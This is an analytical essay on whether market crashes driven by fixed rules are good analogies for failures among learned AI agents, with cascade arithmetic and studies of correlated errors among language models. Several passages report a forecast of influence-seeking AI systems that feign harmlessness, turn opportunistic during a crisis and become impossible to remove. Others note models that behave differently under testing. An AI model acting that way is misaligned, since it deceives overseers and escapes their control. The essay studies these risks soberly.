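# Where rule-based automation cascades fail as analogies for learned AI agents

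## Rule-based cascades, learned agents and the forecast that compares them

A cascade is a failure in which each system's automatic response worsens the conditions that trigger the next system's response. Cascades have occurred in stock markets, power grids and computer networks. The best-known financial case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when leading US share indices plunged and recovered in roughly half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders. Writers on AI risk now cite such episodes when describing how large numbers of AI systems might fail at once.

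How much a forecaster can learn from the episodes depends on how closely the older systems resemble the new ones. Most of the older cases involved rule-based automation, meaning software or hardware whose response to each input people specified in advance. The forecasts concern learned agents, which are AI systems that take actions and whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules, such as a language model that can place orders, move money or restart a server. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes conventional trading systems as executing predefined strategies through a rule-based engine, which an agent extends by combining several tasks in one decision process. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) gives a more demanding list of traits: independent pursuit of goals, reasoning from context, collaboration with other systems, long multistep projects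 and continuous learning. Many learned agents lack some of these traits. For example, many do not learn after release, because their developers freeze the model first.

### A program and an agent in a falling market

Suppose ten clients own the same share, and each uses a program whose only instruction is to sell when the price falls 5% below what the client paid. The first client bought at $100, the next at $99, and so on down to $91. Bad news takes the price to $95, and the first program sells. If each sale lowers the price by a dollar, the price drops to $94. That is below the second program's limit of $94.05, so it sells too, and the process continues until all ten have sold and the price is $85. If each sale lowers the price by only 50 cents, the price stops at $94.50 and no other program sells. Anyone who knew the ten purchase prices and the effect of a sale could work out both outcomes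 beforehand on paper.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes how, in 2011, two Amazon sellers let software set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 0.9963 times the rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times. Each full round took a day and multiplied the price by about 1.266, which is roughly a tenfold rise every ten days. The price reached $23,698,655.93. The rules were so simple that someone who knew both could have predicted the result with basic arithmetic, but neither seller had planned for the other's rule.

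An agent with the instruction "protect this client's savings" and access to the same account differs from the selling program in three ways that matter for the comparison.

Nobody can look up what the agent will do when the price is down 5%. It might sell, hold, buy insurance against a further fall or ask the client. The instruction does not settle the matter, and training leaves behind a very large set of numbers with no line in it that a reader could find and check. Developers can run tests, which give them a sample of the agent's behaviour. The program's owner has a complete statement of it. (A statement of one program's behaviour, that is. As the booksellers found, readable rules help only someone who has all of them.)

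The agent's response also changes with context and with training. The program responds to a 5% fall in the same way on an ordinary day as on the first day of a war. The agent may read the headlines, the client's age or a stray remark in its instructions, and any of these may alter its response to the same fall. A new version of the underlying model may also alter it, even if the client's instruction stays the same.

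Finally, the agent's response may depend on its beliefs about others, which here means only predictions about them that change what it does. The selling program responds only to the price, so nine other programs about to sell make no difference to it until they have sold. The agent might sell at minus 2% because it predicts a rush at minus 5%, or hold at minus 10% because it predicts that others will hold. The person who chose the 5% rule may have made such predictions too, but they stayed fixed once the rule was in use. With agents, a cascade could begin on expectation alone, before the price has moved. Agents might also hold through a fall that would have set off all ten programs.

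### Learners between the two

All three differences are matters of degree. A rule with a thousand exceptions is hard to read. An agent told to "sell at minus 5%, whatever happens", inside software that blocks every other order, is almost a rule. Many real systems will combine rules and agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* predicts that most institutions will adopt "bounded autonomy", in which agents prepare orders and analyse trades but do not start large-scale trading on their own.

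Simple trial-and-error learners belong somewhere in the middle. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, separates older trading algorithms, which follow their owners' instructions, from algorithms that find their own strategies. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains the common method, Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every pairing of a situation and an action, and each entry is an estimate of what that action pays in that situation. After each try it adjusts the entry. In the simplest form,

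new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest experience. (Fuller versions add the value of the situation the action leads to.) Most of the time the algorithm picks the action with the highest entry, and occasionally it tries another, less often as learning goes on.

Suppose that at minus 5% the entry for holding is 10, the entry for selling is 8, and α is 0.25. The algorithm holds. One day holding pays nothing, so its entry drops to 7.5. From then on the algorithm sells, and because it rarely holds again, it gets little evidence that holding usually pays. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on even a cold one.

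The effect dominated an experiment in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which had Q-learners and language models play investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. If the economy is bad enough, the fund fails whatever they do, and if it is good enough, the fund survives even when everyone leaves. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do. The Q-learners all left, even when the economy was strong and they had no reason to. The language models always stayed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, though, identical language models with identical instructions made different choices because, as their written reasoning showed, they had formed different beliefs about what the other investors would do. When each investor was given its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy,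 the language models' beliefs and actions became more alike, but the Q-learners did not respond to the extra information.

This is one stylised game, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to a real market. But the two designs failed in opposite ways under the same conditions, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast about "AI agents" in general.

Q-learners can also behave strategically without any beliefs. In simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, which kept their joint profits high. When the market had little random noise, they did this because aggressive trading had brought aggressive trading in return. When noise was high, they did it because a few bad experiences had led them to avoid aggressive strategies, a result Goldstein labels "artificial stupidity". In a more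 elaborate version, where the algorithms can anticipate how events will develop, several of them together pushed a price above its proper value without communicating, then sold at the expense of traders who follow trends.

| System | Can someone read its response in advance? | What changes the response? | Does it depend on beliefs about others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that sells at minus 5% | Yes, from the rule | An edit to the rule | No |
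| Basic Q-learner | Only after training, from its table | The payoffs it meets while learning | No, though others' actions affect its payoffs |
| Q-learner that plans ahead | In part, after training | Payoffs and its estimate of what comes next | Indirectly, through how it expects the market to move |
| Language-model agent | No; tests give samples | Training, instructions and whatever it reads | Often |

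A system's place in the table also affects how much we can trust experiments on it. Goldstein argues that simulations with algorithms are quite credible guides to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. That seems right for a table of payoffs, as long as the simulated market resembles the real one. The argument is much weaker for language models. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use.

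### The forecast at issue

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the scenario in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". Companies and governments hand AI systems more and more work in the economy, the law and the armed forces. Training selects for systems that perform well, and some of these are influence-seeking, meaning that they act to gain or keep power over events whatever task people gave them. While they are weak, they make themselves useful and appear harmless. Occasionally a system fails badly, as when an automated company absconds with its funds. People deal with these small failures and keep growing more dependent on the systems. Eventually society could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once for a shared reason, and the influence-seeking systems then have less to gain by behaving well. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack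 causes a few automated systems to go wrong, which makes the disturbance larger. This pushes more systems outside the conditions they met in training, and they fail too, while frightened people add failures of their own. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

Christiano put no probability on this, said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and thought any precise picture of catastrophe was unlikely to be right in its details. The essay does not specify which systems fail, what they do, or what makes a shock recoverable. A forecaster needs a version that someone could later judge right or wrong. One possible version is that, before a stated year, AI systems at several independent organisations will fail one after another during a war, disaster or cyberattack, and the organisations will be unable to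 restore the lost services within a stated period.

That could come true in two different ways. Agents might malfunction because conditions have become strange, with each still trying to do its job. Or some might stop doing their jobs because the crisis gives them an opportunity. Past rule-based cascades offer some evidence about malfunction but very little about opportunism, because a program that sells after a 5% drop just follows its rule. A forecaster who treats the two as one risk will be more confident about opportunism than those cases justify.

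### The 2010 crash as an analogy

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column written after the internet outages of late 2025, makes the comparison through a story set in July 2028. A small bug at a major provider takes down many internet services. The services' agents start servers at rival cloud firms, where other agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and shut customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. The column likens this to a flash crash across every networked system in the world, with every agent doing what its owner intended.

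Nearly all of that story would work without learned agents. "If the main service fails, start servers elsewhere" and "if requests surge, block new customers" are both written rules. The only exception is the stock market, where millions of small investors' agents invent trading strategies and chase one another. That part requires systems whose behavior nobody could have read from written rules beforehand. The order of events is plausible enough, but the story is little help in working out what difference training, context and beliefs would make.

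*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 2010 crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control. It emphasizes that the move to high-speed automated trading took years, while the collapse took minutes. This difference in pace carries over to Christiano's scenario, where dependence also builds slowly and failure comes fast. The paper acknowledges that nobody died in the crash and that humans lost no autonomy. The market also regained nearly all its losses within the hour, so the crash is poor evidence for the claim that society could not recover.

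Officials use the comparison to look for remedies. Breeden warned in June 2026 that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices cross a set limit. Breeden added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reported that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee had sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including about their herding behaviour.

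The analogy can also understate the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that later research found trading algorithms had contributed to the 2010 crash but had not caused it. It then raises the possibility, which had no close counterpart in 2010, that a handful of AI models could make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look unrelated. For example, ten clients might choose ten different savings agents that all run on the same model.

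### The questions a forecaster has to answer

Anyone who argues from an old cascade to Christiano's scenario has several things to establish, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. What happened in the past case? The forecaster needs to know which system acted first, on what signal, and how strongly each response pushed the next.
2. Would learned agents fail together? If the ten savings agents share a model they may act almost as one, or they may differ enough that some buy while others sell.
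3. How do agents behave in conditions unlike those of their training and testing? A war or a major cyberattack is likely to produce such conditions.
4. Do agents act on what they expect others to do? This bears on whether they would join a rush, get ahead of it or, in the case of influence-seeking systems, wait for it.
5. Is there time to intervene? People may need minutes to notice a problem that runs its course in seconds.
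6. Does stopping the agents restore the system? Switching off ten selling programs ends their selling. Switching off agents that also run payments or power may start a second failure.
7. How far should all this move the probability, and which lessons of the old case should the forecaster drop?

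## Establishing how a past cascade worked

Establishing what happened in an old crash is harder than it sounds, because people settle on a culprit quickly. In a survey taken a month after the 2010 flash crash, over 80% of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed computer systems and high-frequency trading, according to the economist Andrei Kirilenko's slides *The Flash Crash*. In LSE's *AI and the stock market* (2025), the researcher Maximilian Goehmann attributed the crash to small data errors and to many algorithms with similar settings that triggered one another. The trading records fit neither account well.

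One protection against this is to fill in the same six items for every case:

1. **Trigger.** What started it? Was it a common trigger, one that reached many systems at once?
2. **Response rule.** What did each system do, in response to which input, and by how much?
3. **Shared resource.** What did all the systems draw on, so that one system's response affected the others?
4. **What each system could observe.** Which facts did it lack that would have changed the outcome?
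5. **What stopped it.** If several things happened at about the same time, list them all.
6. **What restored service.** This needs its own entry because a closed market has stopped falling but is no use to anyone.

For some famous failures, there is little to record under the second item because no chain of responses is needed to explain them. The trading firm Knight Capital lost money in 2012 because of its own faulty software, and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 came from one bad update that reached millions of computers directly.

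The best sources are official inquiries that had access to individual trades. For 1987, this is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report after its chairman. For 2010, it is a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a preliminary version from 18 May and a final version from 30 September. Forecasters should use the final version.

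The main academic study of the 2010 crash is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had records of every trade in the central market, with account numbers. The regulators' report drew partly on an early version of the study, so the study is not an independent check on that report. Albert Kyle had also worked on the staff of the 1987 inquiry.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

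Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to try to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market, so the fund sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. Most of the firms running these models sold index futures instead of shares. These are contracts whose value follows a whole share index, and they were quicker and cheaper to trade. The selling lowered futures prices, and other traders, called index arbitrageurs, then bought the futures and sold the shares in the index. This spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

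On Wednesday 14 October the US government announced a monthly trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets expected. The same morning, news came that members of a congressional committee were filing a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices fell and portfolio insurers began to sell. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion under portfolio insurance. Under their models the insurers should have sold $12 billion even on the lower figure, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

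On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures and nearly $2 billion of shares, together about 15% of the day's trading in the two markets. One institution sold 13 batches of shares, each worth just under $100 million. After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York exchange's order system drove away many arbitrageurs, whose purchases had been supporting futures prices. Futures ended the day down 29%.

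Before trading opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. Prices jumped, but the futures lost 27% between 10:00 and 12:15. The Chicago exchange then suspended trading in them, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When the futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The Dow began to rise again at around 2 p.m., as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

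The futures halt is the closest thing to an experiment in the record. Prices rose when the insurers' selling stopped and fell when it resumed. But the halt also hid the very low futures price, which had been frightening buyers of shares, so the pause in selling may not be the only reason prices rose. The buybacks may also get too much credit. By Tuesday afternoon, most insurance programs had finished selling or their clients had suspended them, according to Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review by the finance professor Hayne Leland for the UK government.

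### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the market was already down about 3% after bad news on European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are electronically traded index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the company's program sell faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, although the company had once taken five hours over one of similar size.

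The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard comes on when a chain of orders is about to move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the reopening price. The E-mini steadied and soon began to climb, and by 3:08 it was almost back to where it had started.

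Many individual shares kept falling after the pause, partly because of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share once it drops to a chosen price. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these trades were later cancelled, while many others at poor prices stood. The market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered, according to the regulators' report as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*.

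If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the pause and finished a few minutes later, it sold more than half of its total while the price was steady or rising. The quantity of selling therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. The price also depended on the number of buyers, which rose from hardly any before the pause to plenty afterwards.

| Item | October 1987 | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trade figures and a tax bill, which everyone saw | One fund's large sale in a falling market |
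| Response rule | Sell over 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall | Sell 9% of the last minute's volume; stop-loss orders sell at a set price |
| Shared resource | Buyers' money; New York's order system | Buy orders for the E-mini, then for single shares |
| What each could observe | Prices and its own formula, but not the other insurers' plans | The program used only volume; other traders saw prices and orders, but not who was selling or why |
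| What stopped it | Insurers finishing or suspending; buybacks; for 45 minutes, the futures halt | The five-second pause and the return of buyers |
| What restored service | The Federal Reserve's promise of cash; buybacks; reopened exchanges | The reopening auction; cancelled trades after the close |

A power grid gives a simpler case. A protective relay measures the current on a transmission line and disconnects the line if the current stays above a set limit. Suppose three identical lines each carry 80 units and each relay's limit is 100. A storm brings down one line, and its load moves to the other two, which now carry 120 each. Their relays disconnect them and the area loses power. If each line had been carrying 60, the other two would have carried 90 each and stayed connected. The trigger is the storm, and the shared resource is spare capacity on the lines. Each relay measures only its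 own line and predicts nothing about the other relays. A grid operator who knows the loads and the limits can work out the whole sequence in advance.

### The feedback arithmetic

Suppose that each 1% fall in the price causes automatic selling that lowers the price by a further g%. The number g is the feedback strength. An initial shock of s% then leads to a second fall of gs%, a third of g²s%, and so on, so the total fall is

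T = s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

Multiplying every term by g gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves T − gT = s, and therefore

T = s / (1 − g).

With a 3% shock and g = 0.5, the successive falls are 3%, 1.5%, 0.75% and so on, for a total of 6%. The total is 15% at g = 0.8 and 30% at g = 0.9, so a small error in g changes the result a lot as g approaches 1. At g = 1 every round takes off another 3%, and above 1 each round is larger than the one before, so the total has no limit. No real price falls forever, so something outside the formula has to end such a cascade, such as sellers running out of shares, an exchange halting trading, or new buyers arriving.

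The ten clients in the earlier example had selling limits 95 cents apart, so a one-dollar fall in the price set off about one sale. When each sale lowered the price by a dollar, g was about 1.05 and all ten sold, but when each sale lowered it by 50 cents, g was about 0.53 and the selling died out.

The calculation is different for the 2010 program, because it responded to volume rather than price. Suppose fast traders passed each contract it sold among themselves, generating v contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would then sell another 0.09v contracts for each one it had sold. Its sales would keep growing if v exceeded about 11, and a smaller v would still speed them up.

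For a fixed rule that responds to price, someone could in principle calculate g before anything goes wrong. It is the product of three numbers:

g = a × r × k,

where a is the share of the market under the rule, r is the percentage of those holdings that the rule sells for each 1% fall, and k is the percentage by which the price drops when sellers unload 1% of the whole market.

For portfolio insurance r was about 2. With $60 billion to $90 billion under insurance in a market worth about $3.5 trillion, a was between 1.7% and 2.6%. (Foresight's review prints a figure of 0.2% to 0.3%, but its own dollar amounts give 2% to 3%, which is a reason to redo a source's arithmetic before borrowing it.)

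It is difficult to estimate k, the percentage by which a share price falls when 1% of a company's shares are sold. Economists had usually assumed that k was at most 1. With k = 1, g is between 0.03 and 0.05, and a 3% shock grows to less than 3.2%. On that assumption, portfolio insurance could not have caused the crash. Leland, whose firm was the largest portfolio insurer, made a similar argument in 1988.

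Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this assumption fails for a whole market. They measure time by trading activity instead of by the clock, and estimate that a day in index futures equals about 225 days in a less heavily traded share. So selling 5% of one day's volume in the futures is like selling 5% of that share's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their method predicts that the insurers' sales in 1987 would cause a 16.8% fall, while the usual assumption predicts 0.63%. The actual fall was about 32%.

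That ratio implies a k of about 27, which puts g between 0.9 and 1.4. This is a rough calculation, since a smaller estimate of the market's size would raise g, and the insurers' failure to keep up with their own models lowered it. But the rule is the same in both versions, and changing k alone moves the outcome from harmless to one that does not settle.

The series stops settling when g reaches 1, which happens at a share of the market equal to 1/(rk). With r = 2, that is half the market if k is 1 and under 2% if k is 27. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives a similar critical share for AI agents that manage people's savings. Its main simulations, however, let the effect on price grow with the square root of the unabsorbed selling, so four times the selling moves the price only twice as far. A constant g would therefore exaggerate the later rounds of a large cascade.

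Even Kyle and Obizhaeva's method predicts a fall of only 0.6% for 2010, but the actual fall was 5.1%. The fund's sale was 1.5% of an average day's volume, compared with 67% for the insurers' sales in 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the sale magnified its effect, which fits the evidence that buyers were briefly missing.

### Why nobody had the total in 1987

Each insurer knew its own formula and clients. To calculate g, someone would have had to add up the holdings of all of them, and nobody was in a position to do that.

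The economist Sanford Grossman described the problem two months before the crash, in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (1987). A fund that wants protection can buy a put option, a contract that gives it the right to sell at a fixed price. If many funds want protection, puts become expensive, and the high price shows everyone that many investors plan to sell in a fall. Portfolio insurance imitated a put with a trading rule, which has no market price. Grossman concluded that, without that price, investors who might have kept money ready to buy in a fall would not know how much to keep. Some brokers announced large insurance orders in advance, a practice known as "sunshine trading", but this revealed only individual orders, not the total.

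Traders' ignorance of how much portfolio insurance was in use also affected prices before the crash. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) models a market in which traders underestimate how much buying comes from portfolio insurance. They mistake some of that buying for a sign of good news, which pushes prices too high, and prices drop once they learn their mistake.

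The same ignorance raised k. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models investors who learn from prices. When the price falls, most of them suspect that somebody has bad news, so they hold off from buying. According to the article *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, the price in this model can fall by 30% if portfolio insurance covers 5% of the market and nobody else knows about it, but falls by 1% if everybody knows.

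For comparison, Leland cites the Japanese government's sale of over $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT on a single day in October 1988. The sale was about four times what the insurers had sold on 19 October 1987, yet the price hardly moved. Buyers knew who was selling and why. One planned sale of one company's shares is weak evidence about a panic, but it shows that we can infer little from the size of a sale without knowing what buyers think it means.

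So even for fixed rules, g depends partly on beliefs. Someone who had every insurer's formula would still have needed to know what the other investors thought was happening. As Kyle and Obizhaeva note, people in the markets discussed beforehand whether portfolio insurance might cause a meltdown, but they had no numbers to persuade the doubters.

### How far these were rule-based events

Forecasters who cite the two crashes as examples of rule-based automation are only partly right. One way to sort the evidence is to ask whether each party would have acted the same way if it had no opinion about what others would do.

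Given the same inputs, the portfolio insurers' models of 1987 would have acted the same way again, as would the program that sold 9% of volume in the 2010 flash crash, the stop-loss orders and the relays on the power lines. These cases are evidence about systems that follow fixed rules, and may not show how a cascade among learned agents would work.

According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, a group of aggressive traders in 1987 understood the portfolio insurers' strategies, could see that the insurers had fallen behind in their selling, and sold first in the hope of buying back at a lower price. Some US fund managers also sold American shares in London on Monday morning to get ahead of the selling they expected in New York. The episode is good evidence that people will try to profit from a rule they can predict. It is hard to tell from it how much that deepens a crash.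 On the Friday before, the traders sold $1.4 billion of shares but also bought $1.1 billion, so their net selling was small beside the $2.1 billion of futures that the insurers sold that day.

The insurers also departed from their own rules. On the Monday, a trader at Leland's firm said that placing every order the model required would send the futures market to zero, and was advised to hold back. Insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much that day as they did. The 1987 crash is therefore not an example of rules running without supervision, and systems that nobody is restraining could do worse.

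In 2010 the decisions came from the other side of the market. According to FOW's account of the regulators' report, some firms' trading systems shut down automatically, and people then had to decide what to do. Some offered to trade less or on worse terms, and others stopped. The shutdowns followed rules, but the decisions afterwards were judgements. Only some of these were strategic, in that they depended on predicting what somebody else would do. A trader who worried that the exchanges would later cancel the day's trades was making that kind of prediction, while one who feared that some terrible event had occurred was guessing about the world.

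High-frequency traders are the hardest to classify. Leland describes them as reversing course shortly before the pause, when they sold about 2,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. Both findings can be true, because a program that always keeps its holdings small will buy when a big seller arrives and then sell once it reaches its limit, without any change in the program. The combined holdings of all the short-term traders in the study, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. But the fast traders' ordinary behaviour also fits a strategy of trading against slower traders before they can update their prices. If so, the programmers had built predictions about other traders into the programs, which is one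 way a fixed rule can carry out a strategy.

A forecaster can use the insurers' formulas and the 9% rule as evidence of how automatic responses add up. People were acting on beliefs when they sold ahead of the insurers, when the insurers held back, and when buyers hesitated. The forecaster should compare this behavior with what learned agents do when they have to predict others.

Even the parts that did follow rules surprised people, because nobody had compared the rules. The fund's program sold more when volume was high, and the fast traders' habit of keeping few contracts produced high volume whenever somebody sold a lot. Either rule was harmless alone, as with the two booksellers. Goehmann is right that the algorithms of 2010 made one another's behaviour worse, but they did not need similar settings to do it. The fund's program and the fast traders' programs followed quite different rules,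 whereas the insurers of 1987 sold together because their formulas were alike.

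## Checking whether agents will fail together

Unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, ten savings agents that run on ten different models share no formula. They may still make the same mistakes, because their developers trained them on much of the same text and used similar methods to shape their answers. Finding these shared mistakes requires giving many models the same tasks and counting how often they fail on the same ones, since there are no formulas to compare.

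One system can have both problems. A firm that lets a language model manage a client's savings may also put it inside software that sells automatically after a large loss. A forecaster who measures only how alike the models are will overlook that software.

### The risk floor and the effective number

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Every agent's error has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. (In the feedback formula, r meant something else, the rate at which a rule sells.)

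The variance of the group's average error is a sum of N² terms, one for each pairing of agents, divided by N². In N of these pairings an agent meets itself, and each contributes σ². The other N(N − 1) pair two different agents and contribute rσ² on average. Therefore

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

The first part shrinks as the group grows. The second part, rσ², stays the same however many agents join. It is the risk floor, which is how much of the group's combined error remains because the agents' errors are correlated.

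The same result can be expressed as a number of agents. The average of n fully independent agents has a variance of σ²/n. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of decision-makers:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

For 1,000 agents with r = 0.5, n is 1,000 / 500.5, or just under 2. For a million agents, n is still about 2, because it approaches 1/r as the group grows. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small test would probably miss, makes 1,000 agents equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

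The formula describes how far a group leans in one direction at a given moment. It leaves out feedback, whose strength g then determines how much further the disturbance goes.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as traders. Each model responded to the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. If a share worth $120 is trading at $100, a competent trader buys it, so models that all buy are agreeing for a good reason. The paper therefore estimated how each model normally responded to the gap and removed that part from its responses. It then compared what was left, such as a reaction to the trend or to an analyst's tone, across all 21 pairs of models.

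These leftover reactions were correlated, and more strongly among capable models. A pair's average score on general benchmarks, together with whether the two models shared a provider, accounted for 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the benchmark. Sharing a provider had no significant effect by itself. The leftover variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. This risk floor was about half the variance of one model, so the effective number of models was about 2.

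The finding about capability is less certain than 21 pairs would suggest, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could affect all six. The finding about providers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, but 21 pairs come from seven models, and any seven of the eight form only three same-company pairs. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removes some randomness and makes the models look more alike than single runs would. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the study is better evidence of a trend than of how correlated the strongest current systems are.

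A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the trend and modifies the result on providers. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, their answers matched 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (compared with 13% for random guesses) and 60% of the time on the second (compared with 33%). More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

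In this study, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which models matched on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. A comparison of three pairs of models could easily miss an effect of that size, so the two studies are compatible. Models from the same company are somewhat more alike, but most of the similarity remains when models come from different companies.

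Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The 60% figure can't be used as r in the formula, because many test questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which people would often choose too. Two further experiments by Kim and colleagues show more clearly what the figure means in practice. In one, a model graded other models' answers and marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake itself, so a model used to check another may miss the errors they share. The other simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a model picked at random. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with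 about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, but the others gained little from having 20 firms to apply to.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r directly by giving small open models questions that test for popular misconceptions. Copies of the same model had an average r of 0.68, so ten copies were worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models r was 0.40, so ten agents running different models would be worth 2.2. Adding copies did not improve accuracy, and a market of 40 did about as well as one copy.

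Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised r from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Many companies use some form of this training, so their models could become more alike without any company copying another.

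The highest estimate comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

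For different models, an r of 0.4 to 0.5 is a reasonable starting value, which gives a large group an effective number between 2 and 2.5. If correlation keeps rising with capability, newer models will be above that range. Copies of one model need a higher value, unless their users set them up differently. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, r dropped from 0.60 to 0.44, which was almost as much variety as mixing models provided.

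### When agreement helps and when it harms

A high r is not always bad. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share, in which language-model agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced random traders. The models that corrected mispricing most aggressively had the smallest pricing errors. When every trader was an agent, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 with the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6.

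The researchers then gave each agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error now grew as agents joined. In a market of only agents, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only random traders. With ordinary, mixed comments, every order had pushed the price towards the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of orders did so for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

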